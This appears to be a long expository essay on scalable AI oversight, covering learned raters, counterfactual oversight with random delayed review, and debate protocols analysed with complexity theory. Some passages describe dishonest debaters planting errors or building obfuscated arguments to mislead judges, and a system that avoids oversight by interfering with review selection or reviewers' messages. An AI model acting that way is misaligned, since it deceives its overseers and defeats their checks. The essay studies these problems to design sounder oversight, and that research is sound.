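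The most widely used way to save human time is a learned rating model, as in RLHF, which rates most of the outputs in people's place. In the 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues got human feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its surroundings. Raters took three to five seconds per comparison, and each task took 30 minutes to five hours of their time. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour. For the video games, about 5,000 comparisons cost roughly $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing cost about $25. Labour was already the larger expense, even though the rating model had reduced the number of judgements about a thousandfold.

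Those judgements were unusually cheap, at less than a cent each. If each had taken an expert a full day at $50 an hour, 5,000 of them would have cost $2 million. A learned rater reduces the number of human judgements needed, but it doesn't reduce the cost of each hard one.

Active learning reduces the number further by asking people about the cases the model can learn most from. The 2017 system trained three predictors of human preferences and mostly showed people the pairs of clips on which the predictors disagreed. Disagreement was a crude measure of which pairs were worth asking about, and on some tasks this method worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

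More recent results are much better. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) compared several ways of training a language model with nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on choices between pairs of answers. The baseline method collected all the choices first, using answers from the original model, and then trained on those choices. The new method updated the model after every 64 choices, generated fresh answers each time, and used a measure of its own uncertainty to decide which answers to compare. With fewer than 20,000 choices, it matched what the baseline achieved with 200,000.

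However, no people took part in the training. A larger model trained on real human feedback made the choices and judged the results. Real raters get tired, disagree with one another and make mistakes that a simulator may not reproduce. Asghari and colleagues also projected that a million choices would eventually match the results of a billion, but this extends the trend far beyond their data.

Semi-supervised reinforcement learning trains a system on many attempts of which only some have a reliable rating. Finn, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, took up the idea for robots, whose success may depend on things that are hard to measure, such as the user's emotional state. Christiano proposed a version for oversight that uses a cheap automatic score, R, on every attempt. In a small random fraction of attempts, ε, a person also gives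 a careful score, A, and the system receives an additional reward of (A − R)/ε. On average the system receives

R + ε × (A − R)/ε = A,

which is the same as if the person had scored everything.

Suppose an assistant books a trip and gets an automatic score of 0.8 for finding a low price, but a person would give it 0.7 because the connection is too tight. If people check 1% of bookings, the assistant gets a correction of −10 on one such booking in a hundred and none on the others. The corrections average −0.1 per booking, which is the difference between the two scores. But an occasional −10 among rewards of 0.8 makes learning erratic, so the system needs many attempts for the corrections to average out.

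A better automatic score makes the corrections smaller. Christiano suggested training a model to predict the person's score and setting ε to about the size of its typical error. If the prediction is usually off by 0.01, then people check 1% of attempts and a typical correction is about 1, similar in size to the reward itself. Checking also has to be rare enough to afford. If a careful evaluation costs ten times as much as an attempt, checking 1% of attempts adds 10% to the total cost, and checking 10% doubles it.

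Wei Dai questioned whether systems trained this way would keep up with ordinary reinforcement learning. A system with a simple reward can evaluate many possible actions with little computation before choosing one. If a system instead has to predict a complicated human judgement of each action, it may be able to consider fewer actions, and it may predict some of the judgements badly.

Developers can also get ratings from an AI model that follows written principles, an approach Anthropic introduced in 2022 as constitutional AI. One principle might be that an answer should admit when the evidence is weak. The model compares two answers against the principles, and its preferences replace those of human raters. People still have to write the principles and check how the model applies them, but this checking need not grow with the number of ratings. If the model makes mistakes in 5% of its ratings,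 a random sample of about 1,800 is enough to estimate that rate to within one percentage point, whether the model has made a hundred thousand ratings or a billion. At 15 minutes per check, this takes about 450 hours, though checkers will find only the mistakes they can recognise.

### Acting before the person answers

A system can keep working while people make their judgements. The 2017 experiments ran three processes at once: the system practised using predicted ratings, people compared clips, and the predictor learned from each comparison as it arrived. Latency, the time a system must wait for a human judgement before continuing, was therefore close to zero for most of the training.

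Christiano extended this to systems in use. *Human in counterfactual loop* describes a machine that buys assets or operates heavy equipment, and would normally need a person to approve each action. Instead, whenever it needs approval, the machine predicts what a person would say if consulted and acts on the prediction straight away. Each case also has a small chance, such as 0.001%, of being sent to a person, who may give a verdict long after the action. The predictor learns from these verdicts. This is counterfactual oversight, because the machine usually acts on a predicted judgement that nobody actually makes.

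Suppose a trading system places 10 million orders a day. It sends 0.001% of them, or 100, to reviewers, who each spend a working day on one order. At $50 an hour, the review costs $40,000 a day, or less than half a cent per order placed. Because no order waits for a reviewer, the reviewers can also consult experts, take an extra day to decide, or vote. Christiano thought a democracy could even replace the individual reviewer, though he expected a few practical problems.

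The system will still make mistakes while it waits to learn about them. Suppose it wrongly approves a type of order that reviewers would reject, and places 10,000 of them a day. On average it will place 100,000 before the random draw selects one, which takes ten days. The verdict takes another day, during which it places 10,000 more. If one verdict is enough to correct the prediction, the expected number of bad orders is

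1/ε + λL = 100,000 + 10,000 = 110,000,

where ε is the chance of review, λ is the number of bad orders per day and L is the delay in days.

Here, reviewing so few orders does much more harm than responding slowly. If reviewers answered within an hour, the total number of bad orders would fall only to about 100,400. If they still took a day but the system sent them 0.1% of its orders, the total would fall to 11,000, though this would require 10,000 reviewers. At that rate, most of the remaining bad orders would come from the delay, so faster answers would start to matter.

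A good predictor may not need an example of the exact mistake. From someone saying "Please be careful with those boxes", it could predict that the person would object to dropping them. Christiano still gave two reasons for consulting people sometimes. A weak predictor needs regular examples to learn from, and people who are rarely consulted may forget how to do the job. Keeping people in practice takes little time, since one person could carefully review a few decisions a day from a warehouse with thousands of machines.

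Random selection also addresses a common problem with training data, which is that a model may learn a pattern that holds in its training examples but fails in use. *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, another of Christiano's essays, proposes choosing the cases for review after the system has acted on them. If the system can't predict which cases will be chosen, it can't behave differently in them, and they will differ from the rest only by chance. Good average performance on the reviewed cases is then good evidence of good average performance overall, but weaker evidence about very rare actions. In the trading example, a harmful action that happens once in a million orders would come up for review only about once every 27 years.

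The method also depends on the system's cooperation, because a system acting to avoid oversight could interfere with the selection, the predictor or the messages to reviewers. Christiano thought a person who approves every action would face much the same problem, since a system could also interfere with the messages to that person.

### When the delay still matters

Waiting for people slows training when the next useful question depends on the last answer. Asghari and colleagues used simulated choices, which arrive almost at once. If people took a day to return each batch of 64, the method would need 313 successive batches to collect 20,000 choices, and training would take most of a year. The baseline needs ten times as many choices, but all 200,000 could be collected together in a day if enough people were available. An intermediate method in the same experiments, which restarted training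 after every 400 batches, would wait for people eight times while collecting 200,000 choices.

Collecting all the feedback in advance saves time, but it wastes human work on answers that the improved model would no longer give. According to *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025), this happens because a fixed set of feedback can't adapt to what remains to be explored. Collecting feedback only in advance can also teach the system the wrong behaviour. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, a system playing the tennis-like game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and would return the ball in the same pattern indefinitely. The early clips had not shown this kind of play, so people had no chance to reject it.

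Spreading feedback unevenly over training can limit the delay. Under the 2017 schedule, people answered many questions early on and then fewer, with the rate halving each time the amount of training doubled. The rate was highest when the predictor had learned least, and the system could still get some fresh judgements later.

Changing conditions cause a similar problem after training. If a new kind of fraud appears on Monday morning and a reviewer's verdict arrives on Tuesday, the trading system must spend Monday relying on a predictor that has had no examples of it. A predictor that tracks when events happened may detect a trend and adjust before the verdict arrives, and Christiano expected this ability to become important. If the predictor can't adjust early, the number of bad decisions grows with the delay, as in the formula above. If conditions change every few hours, verdicts that take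 a day may always be out of date.

Correcting an action later may be useless if it can't be undone. *Trial without Error* (2017) used Atari games to test a stricter arrangement, in which a person watched the system learn and blocked dangerous actions before they happened. A second model learned to imitate the person's interventions so that it could take over this job. The experiments revealed serious problems in scaling this up, even though the games were far simpler than most real work.

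A developer could make the system wait only on the few decisions that need it. If 100 of the trading system's 10 million daily orders were irreversible, sending those 100 to reviewers would only double the reviewers' work, and the other orders could go ahead at once. But the system would first have to identify the irreversible orders, and if it relied on its own predictions, a mistake could let one through unreviewed. Waiting a day is also a disadvantage when competitors don't wait. High-frequency trading firms already let algorithms act without human approval because the delay would lose them money, although those algorithms make only a narrow range of decisions.

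## Can a few human checks vouch for a long computation?

Debate saves human time because the judge follows one branch of an argument instead of all of them. Complexity theory, the mathematics of how much time, memory or communication a problem requires, can show how large this saving could be. For a computation with a million input bits, a judge may need to read only about twenty bits to be certain of the right verdict. That result relies on assumptions that people and real AI systems do not meet, and much of the later work tries to remove them.

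### Checking one step

Cross-examination spares the judge from checking the whole computation. One AI debater, the prover, writes out every step. The other, the challenger, disputes one step, and the judge checks only that one. The idea goes back to research at OpenAI in late 2019, which Barnes, Christiano and colleagues described in *Writeup*. The researchers used it to deal with ambiguous language. A debater could ask a saved copy of its opponent what an earlier statement meant. The copy had no access to the rest of the debate, so it could not adjust the meaning to fit later arguments.

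Suppose we want to know whether the string 101101001 contains an even number of ones. A circuit can answer this with a chain of eight gates. Each gate outputs 1 if its two input bits differ and 0 if they are the same. Gate 1 compares the first two bits of the string, and each later gate compares the previous gate's output with the next bit. The last gate outputs 0 if the number of ones is even and 1 if it is odd.

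The string has five ones, so the right output is 1, meaning odd. A dishonest prover plants an error at gate 5 to get the answer "even".

| Gate | Bits to compare | Correct output for those bits | What the prover writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 and 1 | 0 | **1** |
| 6 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 |
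| 8 | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 |

The challenger redoes the computation and names gate 5, which takes three bits because there are eight gates. The judge reads those three bits, then the output that the prover wrote for gate 5, then the two bits that gate 5 compares. Both of those bits are 1, so the gate should output 0, but the prover wrote 1. The prover loses after the judge has read six bits.

Naming gate 8 would not have worked. Its output is the false final answer, but it follows correctly from what the prover wrote earlier. If the prover is honest, every step is correct, so a dishonest challenger has no faulty step to name.

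Reading six bits instead of nine saves little, but the saving grows quickly with the number of gates, because doubling them adds only one bit to the challenger's message. With a million gates, the judge reads 20 bits to find the right gate and three more to check it.

### How many bits the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no function as the smallest number of bits a judge must read, from the input and the debate transcript together, so that the honest debater can always force the right verdict. The judge may choose each bit after seeing the previous ones. The measure ignores the length of the transcript and the work the debaters do.

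Cross-examination gives an upper limit. If a circuit with s gates can compute a function f, then

DQC(f) ≤ log₂(s) + 3,

which is the count from the example, with log₂(s) bits to name a gate and three to check it.

The judge must also read at least about log₂(n) bits if the function depends on all n of its input bits. Each bit the judge reads is 0 or 1, so a judge who reads ℓ bits has fewer than 2^ℓ places they might look. If an input bit is not among those places, changing it never changes the verdict, but sometimes changes the right answer. So 2^ℓ must be larger than n. Letting the judge pick places at random and be wrong a third of the time lowers this limit by at most three bits.

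The main theorem describes everything that a judge can decide this cheaply:

PSPACE/poly = {f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n)}.

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the input, however long it has to run. The suffix "/poly" means that the computer also gets extra information, of polynomial length, that depends only on the input's length. The right-hand side is the set of functions for which the judge reads at most a constant times log n bits. Irving and colleagues showed in 2018 that debates of polynomial length, between debaters with unlimited computing power and before a polynomial-time judge, can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. By the new theorem, the judge needs to read only a logarithmic number of bits to decide any problem that such a debate can decide.

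One half of the proof applies cross-examination to the judge. The prover writes out the computation that the judge would have done, and the challenger points to one step. The other half uses the fact that a judge who reads a × log₂(n) bits can reach fewer than nᵃ places in the transcript. So the debaters can leave out rounds that the judge never reads, and a table of polynomial length can list everything the judge might do.

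Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the number of queries at around 20 for an input of a million bits. Each query reads one bit of the transcript, so the count doesn't measure how much expert time is needed. In the million-gate example, 20 of the 23 bits only give the location of the disputed step, which a person would read as a single page reference. The other three bits make up one judgement. Working out a gate's output from two ones takes a second, but if the disputed step is whether a clinical trial has a serious flaw, the judgement could take a day.

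The theorem also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the challenger always finds the error. It further assumes that every step has a definite right answer and that the judge never makes a mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open what happens when the debaters have limited computing power or the questions are about human values, and whether debates between real language models need as few queries as the theory predicts.

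### When the judge makes mistakes

Checking a single step keeps the judge's mistakes from piling up. If a judge is wrong about one step in ten, the verdict is wrong 10% of the time, whether the computation has eight steps or a million. But a judge who had to approve each of a thousand steps would almost never approve a correct computation, even if they wrongly objected to only one correct step in a hundred.

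Asking more people about the disputed step helps if their mistakes are independent. With five people who are each wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong 0.9% of the time.

Repeating a check with more people makes the majority verdict less reliable when most people make the same mistake. If 60% of people misjudge a certain kind of step, a majority of five will be wrong 68% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. Even if people misjudge only one step in 10,000, a million-step computation contains about a hundred such steps that a dishonest debater could steer towards.

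Checking several different steps can also lead a person to reject true claims, as Zhang, Foster and Sedoc showed in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026). In their model, a person questions a single AI system about a claim and rejects the claim as soon as one check fails. With more checks, the person is less likely to accept a false claim, but also less likely to accept a true one. Suppose a false claim passes each check half the time, and a true claim fails each check 3% of the time because the person slips or the system answers badly. After five checks, the person accepts 3% of false claims and 86% of true ones. After ten, the figures are 0.1% and 74%.

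Smaller checks are also easier to do correctly, which can make up for having more of them. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, five small random checks of a matrix multiplication met the targets for both kinds of error, while redoing the multiplication with the same total effort did not. The researchers assumed the difficulty of each check rather than measuring it, and their simulations used an AI model in place of the person.

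### Flaws that neither debater can find

A challenger with limited computing power may know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. Barnes and Christiano describe this problem in *Debate update*, having found it when they tested debate on physics questions with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often construct what they called an obfuscated argument, which contains a fatal error that is very hard to locate.

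Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Quick tests prove that it has factors, but nobody has found them. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, and splits this into two subclaims, that there is no factor below some number X and that there is none above it. The honest debater knows that the subclaims can't both be true, but can't say which is false without learning something about the factors. The dishonest debater can keep splitting the ranges until almost every subclaim is true. A judge who examines one subclaim will almost certainly find nothing wrong.

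Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could learn to distrust this trick. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart from honest ones, and the method for building them was general. The debater picks a claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has an even chance of being true if their answer is wrong. They assume that claim, then pick another. If the answer is wrong, the chance that ten such claims are all true is only about one in a thousand, so the debater will almost certainly have at least one false assumption to build on, without knowing which.

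Honest arguments can look very similar to obfuscated ones. In two examples from the physics debates, the honest side's argument already had 20 to 30 claims with much of it still to come, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a claim to favour the honest side. If an argument has 60 claims that must all hold, a judge who is 99% sure of each one separately is only 55% sure of the conclusion. The dishonest opponent can then object that there is probably an error somewhere, which is the same objection an honest debater makes to an obfuscated argument.

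Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if random searching would expose a false one. Either the argument must be small enough to search, or a false conclusion must require many false steps. They believed many important decisions have no such argument. An expert may be justifiably 90% sure of something through long experience but unable to write out reasons that a layperson could check one at a time.

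### Writing the whole argument out

One solution is to require the prover to write an argument so complete that a person could check all of it, given enough time. The challenger can then find any flaw with about as much computing as the prover used. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) named this approach "doubly-efficient" because both the honest debaters and the judge have limited computing power.

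Human judgement can be treated as an oracle, which in complexity theory is a box that answers questions but whose workings nobody can inspect. A step of the computation might ask a person whether a clause in a contract is ambiguous. The debaters predict the person's answer from what they have learned about people, and only the judge asks a person. If one debater has justified every passage of a long contract, people need to read only the disputed sentences, and a longer contract does not add to their number. With cross-examination, a constant number of oracle queries is enough to check any computation of polynomial length, as long as the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question.

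People do not always agree, so a second version uses probabilities. In one example, a researcher asks for a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. The prover leaves out one study and predicts that 75% of people would see a clear flaw in it. If the challenger disputes that figure, the judge puts the question to human raters, and the prover wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%.

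Small errors in such predictions can add up over a long computation. The judge therefore needs O(K²) human answers, where K measures how sensitive the final result is to these errors. If no predicted probability is off by more than δ, the probability of the final result must be off by less than Kδ. With the constants in the published protocol, one dispute takes about 20 million human answers when K = 1, because the judge has to check a prediction to within 1/600. A version the researchers verified with the proof checker Lean has different constants. The theorem guarantees only that the number of answers does not grow with the length of the computation.

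The approach also loses the advantage of splitting up the problem, because the prover would have to explain in advance how and why every part works, even for a large piece of software. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, the version of a computation that people can judge may be too long for an AI system to write out, even when the system's own computation is quite short.

### Arguments that survive a few errors

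*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) went back to splitting, but no longer required the second debater to find the flaw. The prover splits a claim into subclaims, and the other debater, called the estimator, states how likely each one is to be true. The prover picks one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim, and at the lowest level a human judgement replaces the estimate. The prover gains points in each round only by correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's error.

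Suppose a dishonest prover divides the possible factors of RSA-2048 into ten ranges and claims that each range is empty. The estimator can give every range a 10% chance of containing the smallest factor. One of the ranges must contain it, so these estimates imply that the prover's overall claim is false. If the prover doesn't know where the factor is either, it can't reliably gain points by challenging one of the estimates.

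However, an estimator can attack a correct argument in the same way, by doubting every step a little, so an honest prover needs a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, for any ε, changing each subanswer with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρ × ε. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, and the majority decides. Overturning the conclusion would take errors in a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4. If all 100 steps of an argument are essential, ρ is 100, and a 1% doubt about each step can be enough to reject the conclusion.

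The protocol rejects a correct argument if the prover can't find a stable way to present it, because an unstable false argument would look the same. Its guarantee applies to the average over many questions, not to each one. The estimator's work grows with 2³𐞥, where q is the number of subclaims in each split, so ten subclaims multiply it by about a billion. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the first preprint's proof that was caused by the definition of stability.

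*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems, with a guarantee for every individual question. The prover splits a claim into subclaims and states which are true. If the conclusion depends too delicately on them, the prover loses at once. Otherwise, the challenger draws a subclaim at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument without knowing which subclaims are false.

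Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 papers support it, and the prover says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so the prover is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. A paper drawn at random from the 66 then has at least a one in four chance of being one the prover got wrong. If the prover says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single error would change the outcome, and the challenger can reject the argument for being too sensitive.

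If an answer is false, one run through d levels of splitting reaches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. For ρ = 4 and three levels, this is at least 1 in 64, so 191 runs give at least a 95% chance of catching the false answer. Each run ends with one judgement, so this takes 191 judgements, whereas splitting every claim into 99 parts at each of the three levels would produce 970,299 claims at the lowest level.

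Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it can use human judgement only by asking for answers. The challenger and the judge together must ask on the order of ρᵈ times. The challenger can use its own predictions of human answers for its share, but this shifts work from people to the machine without reducing the total. For an argument with ten essential steps at each of three levels, ρᵈ is 1,000, which is also the number of claims at the bottom. To get below this limit, a protocol would have to use some knowledge of how people judge, beyond the answers they give.

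### Checking one model without an opponent

Debate also needs two models of similar ability, at least one of which has a reason to tell the truth. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) examined whether one model can convince a judge by itself. An earlier proof had shown that no such method works for all computations. If the result depends on every human answer being right, the judge has to check every answer.

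Chen and colleagues designed protocols for robust computations, whose result stays the same as long as no more than a fraction ε of the human answers are wrong. If the result is false, more than that fraction must be wrong, so the judge can find a wrong answer by checking answers at random. The number of checks needed is roughly proportional to 1/ε. If ε is 2%, then 149 random checks have a 95% chance of finding a wrong answer, whether the computation uses a thousand human answers or a million. The protocols must also ensure that the model asked the right questions and did not change its answers after learning which ones the judge would check. Another of their protocols needs only one query to the oracle (the source of the answers), but works only if the oracle is a certain kind of polynomial. A database can be converted into that form, but nobody knows how to do this for human judgement.

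Many tasks are not robust. In a conference schedule with 200 requirements and one clash, an organiser who checks requirements at random has to check 190 of them for a 95% chance of finding the clash. A misplaced comma in a contract can cost millions. Chen and colleagues suggested making computations more robust by rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer, though this would not remove mistakes that most of the answers share.

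### A test with weak AI judges

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a simple form of debate on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with known answers. A stronger model wrote an answer and argued for it. A critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The comparison condition, called consultancy, had no critic. The judges could see the whole problem and the proposed answer, and no people took part.

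The score, macro-F1, averages how well a judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything does badly. The table shows how many points higher the score was with a critic than without.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 (7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 |
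| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 (could be chance) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (could be chance) |

In the three pairings where debate helped, judges approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. Almost all of the gain came from the critic's opening statement. Further rounds changed few verdicts and did not improve the score. A useful critic could point to something specific, such as an input on which a program fails, much as the challenger names a gate in cross-examination.

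Where debate failed, the critics were no better than the judges at recognising correct answers, and the judges also did less checking of their own. Elasky and colleagues reviewed cases that the judges had decided correctly. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of them without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. When there was a critic, it tended to summarise the objection instead of testing it. The experiment had only five pairings, too few to separate this explanation from general differences in ability between the models. It also measured only the accuracy of the judges' labels and did not train a model on them.

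## Is some reasoning sequential by nature?

A thousand people working together may solve a problem a thousand times faster than one person, or no faster at all, depending on how many steps have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Most complexity theorists believe that every practical method for solving some problems involves this kind of waiting, though nobody has proved it. But once someone has written down every step in a long chain of reasoning, people can check all the steps at the same time.

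### Work and span

The work of a computation, W, is the total number of steps in it. Its span, S, is the length of its longest chain of steps that must come one after another. If p workers share the steps and each does one at a time, the time T that they need lies within these limits:

max(W/p, S) ≤ T ≤ W/p + S.

The lower limit holds because p workers can do at most p steps at once, and the steps in the longest chain must be done one after another however many workers there are. The upper limit holds if nobody sits idle while a step is ready. Whenever all the workers are busy, they complete p steps, which can happen at most W/p times. Whenever somebody is idle, the others must be doing every step that is ready, so the longest remaining chain gets one step shorter, which can happen at most S times.

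Ought's three-level tree contains 252,500 hours of work. A thousand people could finish it in about 253 hours if everyone sent out all their subquestions at once. If everyone instead waited for each answer before asking the next subquestion, the work would take the full 252,500 hours, however many people helped.

Searching a library can be divided almost perfectly among many workers. Suppose someone wants to know which of a million books contains a certain sentence. Checking one book takes one step, and no check depends on another. Combining the results in pairs takes about a million more steps but only 20 rounds, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. The work is about two million steps, and the span is 21. A thousand workers need between 2,000 and 2,021 steps, and a million workers need between 21 and 23.

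Repeated squaring seems impossible to divide among workers. Each step squares the previous number and keeps only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number N. If N is 253 and the first number is 2, the sequence begins 2, 4, 16, 3, 9, 81, 236, 36, 31. (The square of 16 is 256, which leaves a remainder of 3.) To share a million squarings, a second worker would have to start halfway, but finding the halfway number takes the first worker half a million squarings. The work and the span are both a million, so a million workers need as long as one.

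Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner used this in 1996 to design time-lock puzzles, which keep a message secret for a chosen length of time. The key to the message depends on the result of a very long run of squarings, and N is the product of two large secret primes. With a 617-digit N, someone who knows the primes can find the result of a million squarings by doing only about two thousand. As far as anyone knows, everyone else has to do all the squarings in order or find the primes. Rivest published a puzzle in 1999 that he expected to take about 35 years. Bernard Fabrot, a programmer, solved it in 2019 after about three and a half years of computing on one ordinary processor. It took less time than expected because squaring had become faster, and extra processors would not have shortened the wait.

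Work with a long span can still be split into short sessions. A thousand people could each do a thousand squarings and pass the latest number to the next person. This would take as long as one person doing all the squarings. It works because everything the next person needs fits into one number of at most 617 digits.

### Problems that may have no shortcut

Work and span describe a particular method, and another method for the same problem may have a much shorter span. The circuit in the cross-examination example used a chain of eight gates to decide whether a nine-bit string had an even number of ones. The order in which the gates combine the bits doesn't affect the result, so eight gates can combine the bits in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, and reach the same answer in four rounds instead of eight.

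Complexity theory studies whether a problem has any method with a short span. P is the class of problems that one computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, n. NC is the class of problems that many processors can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of log n, using a number of processors that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. For an input of a million bits, the square of log₂ n is about 400. The limit on processors rules out storing the right output for every possible input, because even for inputs of 300 bits that table would have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ entries.

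Every problem in NC is also in P, because one computer can do the work of all the processors in turn. Nobody knows whether every problem in P is in NC. The best candidates for exceptions are the P-complete problems. A problem in P is P-complete if a fast parallel procedure can translate every other problem in P into it. If even one P-complete problem were in NC, every problem in P would be.

The standard example is the circuit value problem, which is to find the output of a given circuit on given inputs. The obvious method works through the gates in order. Some circuits, such as the even-or-odd circuit, have a shortcut, but a solution has to handle every circuit. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) describes less abstract problems that also appear to need long chains. One is predicting the cells of Rule 110, a row of black and white squares that repeatedly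 change colour according to eight simple rules. Another is tracking many colliding particles, which is hard in general because billiard balls bouncing off walls and each other can be set up to carry out any computation. Repeated squaring is a less certain case because nobody has shown that it is P-complete, so it might have a shortcut even if the circuit value problem doesn't.

Liu and colleagues had to assume that some problems in P are inherently sequential, and by early December 2026 nobody had announced a proof either way. AI systems answered several other famous questions in complexity theory that autumn. In *Open No More* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow listed some of OpenAI's results, including a proof that randomness adds no power to computers with very little memory. That proof doesn't help to separate NC from P, because the problems it covers were already known to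 be in NC.

Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP in November is more relevant. VP contains formulas whose highest power is modest and that can be computed with a modest number of additions and multiplications. According to *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, any such calculation can be rearranged to have a depth of about (log n)², so none needs a long chain of steps. Repeated squaring falls outside this class because each squaring doubles the power, so a million squarings raise the starting number to the power 2^1,000,000. Fortnow wrote that the new proof provides no technique for separating the traditional classes, which cover more general kinds of computation.

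Two other results from 2026 are reasons for some caution about beliefs in this field. In June, five researchers proved that bipartite matching is in NC, as Aaronson reported in *Bipartite matching is in NC!* (2026). The task is to pair off two groups so that everyone gets a partner they would accept. The question had been open since the 1980s, though researchers had known since then that the problem could be solved quickly in parallel if the processors could use random numbers. A bigger surprise came in October, when OpenAI disproved the exponential-time hypothesis, which put a lower limit on the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles. Researchers had derived many other hardness results from this hypothesis, as *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), also on Computational Complexity, explains. A fast parallel method for the circuit value problem would be more surprising still, because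 it would apply to every problem in P.

### Producing a chain and checking it

A million squarings may have to be done one after another, but checkers can verify the result in parallel if whoever did the squaring wrote down every intermediate number. A million checkers can each take two neighbouring numbers, square the first, divide by N and compare the remainder with the second. This takes the time of one squaring, and combining their reports takes 20 more rounds. The total work is no smaller than before, but the span falls from a million to 21. With a 617-digit N, the full list would take up about 256 megabytes.

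The same is true of any computation whose steps are easy to check one at a time, including the P-complete problems. Cross-examination uses the same kind of list, but the judge checks only one step.

An AI system might therefore spend months on a chain of reasoning that people could check in an afternoon. They would need the intermediate states, and each step would have to make sense to someone who saw little else. If the system gives only its conclusion, the checkers may have to repeat the whole chain in order.

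### Halving a claim

A prover can also reveal the chain gradually. Suppose the claim is that 2²⁰ (1,048,576) successive squarings turn one number into another. The prover names the number at the halfway point, which splits the claim into two claims about 2¹⁹ squarings each. Naming the midpoints of those gives four claims about 2¹⁸ squarings each, and so on.

| Level | Number of claims | Squarings in each claim |
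|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,048,576 |
| 1 | 2 | 524,288 |
| 2 | 4 | 262,144 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 19 | 524,288 | 2 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1 |

With N = 253, the prover might claim that eight squarings lead from 2 to 31. The midpoint is 9, so the two smaller claims are that four squarings lead from 2 to 9 and four more lead from 9 to 31. The next midpoints are 16 and 236, and the last ones are 4, 3, 81 and 36. That leaves eight claims about single squarings, for example that squaring 81 gives 236, and people can check all eight in parallel.

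If the original claim is false, at least one half is false whatever the midpoint, so there is a false claim at every level, including the last. A challenger who has done the whole computation can always point to a false half, so a judge who follows those choices would see only 20 midpoints and check one squaring.

The construction requires someone who already knows the midpoints. In an amplification tree without a prover, an overseer could ask an assistant for the result of the first 2¹⁹ squarings, but nobody could start on the second half until the answer came back. If every assistant splits the problem the same way, the span for t squarings is twice the span for t/2. After 20 levels, the span is 2²⁰ sequential steps, which is no faster than one person working alone.

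The overseer could instead try every possible midpoint at once. With N = 253 there are 253 candidates, and each produces two claims. Three levels would produce 506³, or about 130 million, claims in place of eight squarings. With a 617-digit N, the first level alone could have more than 10⁶¹⁶ claims. Liu and colleagues describe a similar trade-off, in which guessing an entire sequence of events allows all its steps to be checked in parallel, but the expected number of guesses grows exponentially with the sequence's length. HCH could run searches like these because it has no limit on the number of people, but a tree of any practical size could not.

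Distillation would help if the model could learn to produce the midpoints directly, but that requires a shortcut. The card-shuffling task in the 2018 amplification experiments has one. Applying the same shuffle of 64 items twice is equivalent to applying a single shuffle, which a table with 64 entries can describe. Combining that table with itself gives the table for four shuffles, and 20 doublings, starting from one shuffle, give the table for 2²⁰. The corresponding table for squaring would need an entry for every possible remainder, and nobody has found a compact substitute that doesn't require knowing the primes.

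### Layers and written reasoning

Transformers, the neural networks behind most chatbots, face the same limit. A transformer produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and computes each token by passing numbers through a fixed series of layers. Each layer does many calculations in parallel, but can't start until the previous layer has finished. Liu and colleagues cite proofs that a transformer of fixed depth and precision, if it has to answer without writing anything first, can solve only problems that constant-depth circuits can solve. If NC and P are different, none of those problems is P-complete.

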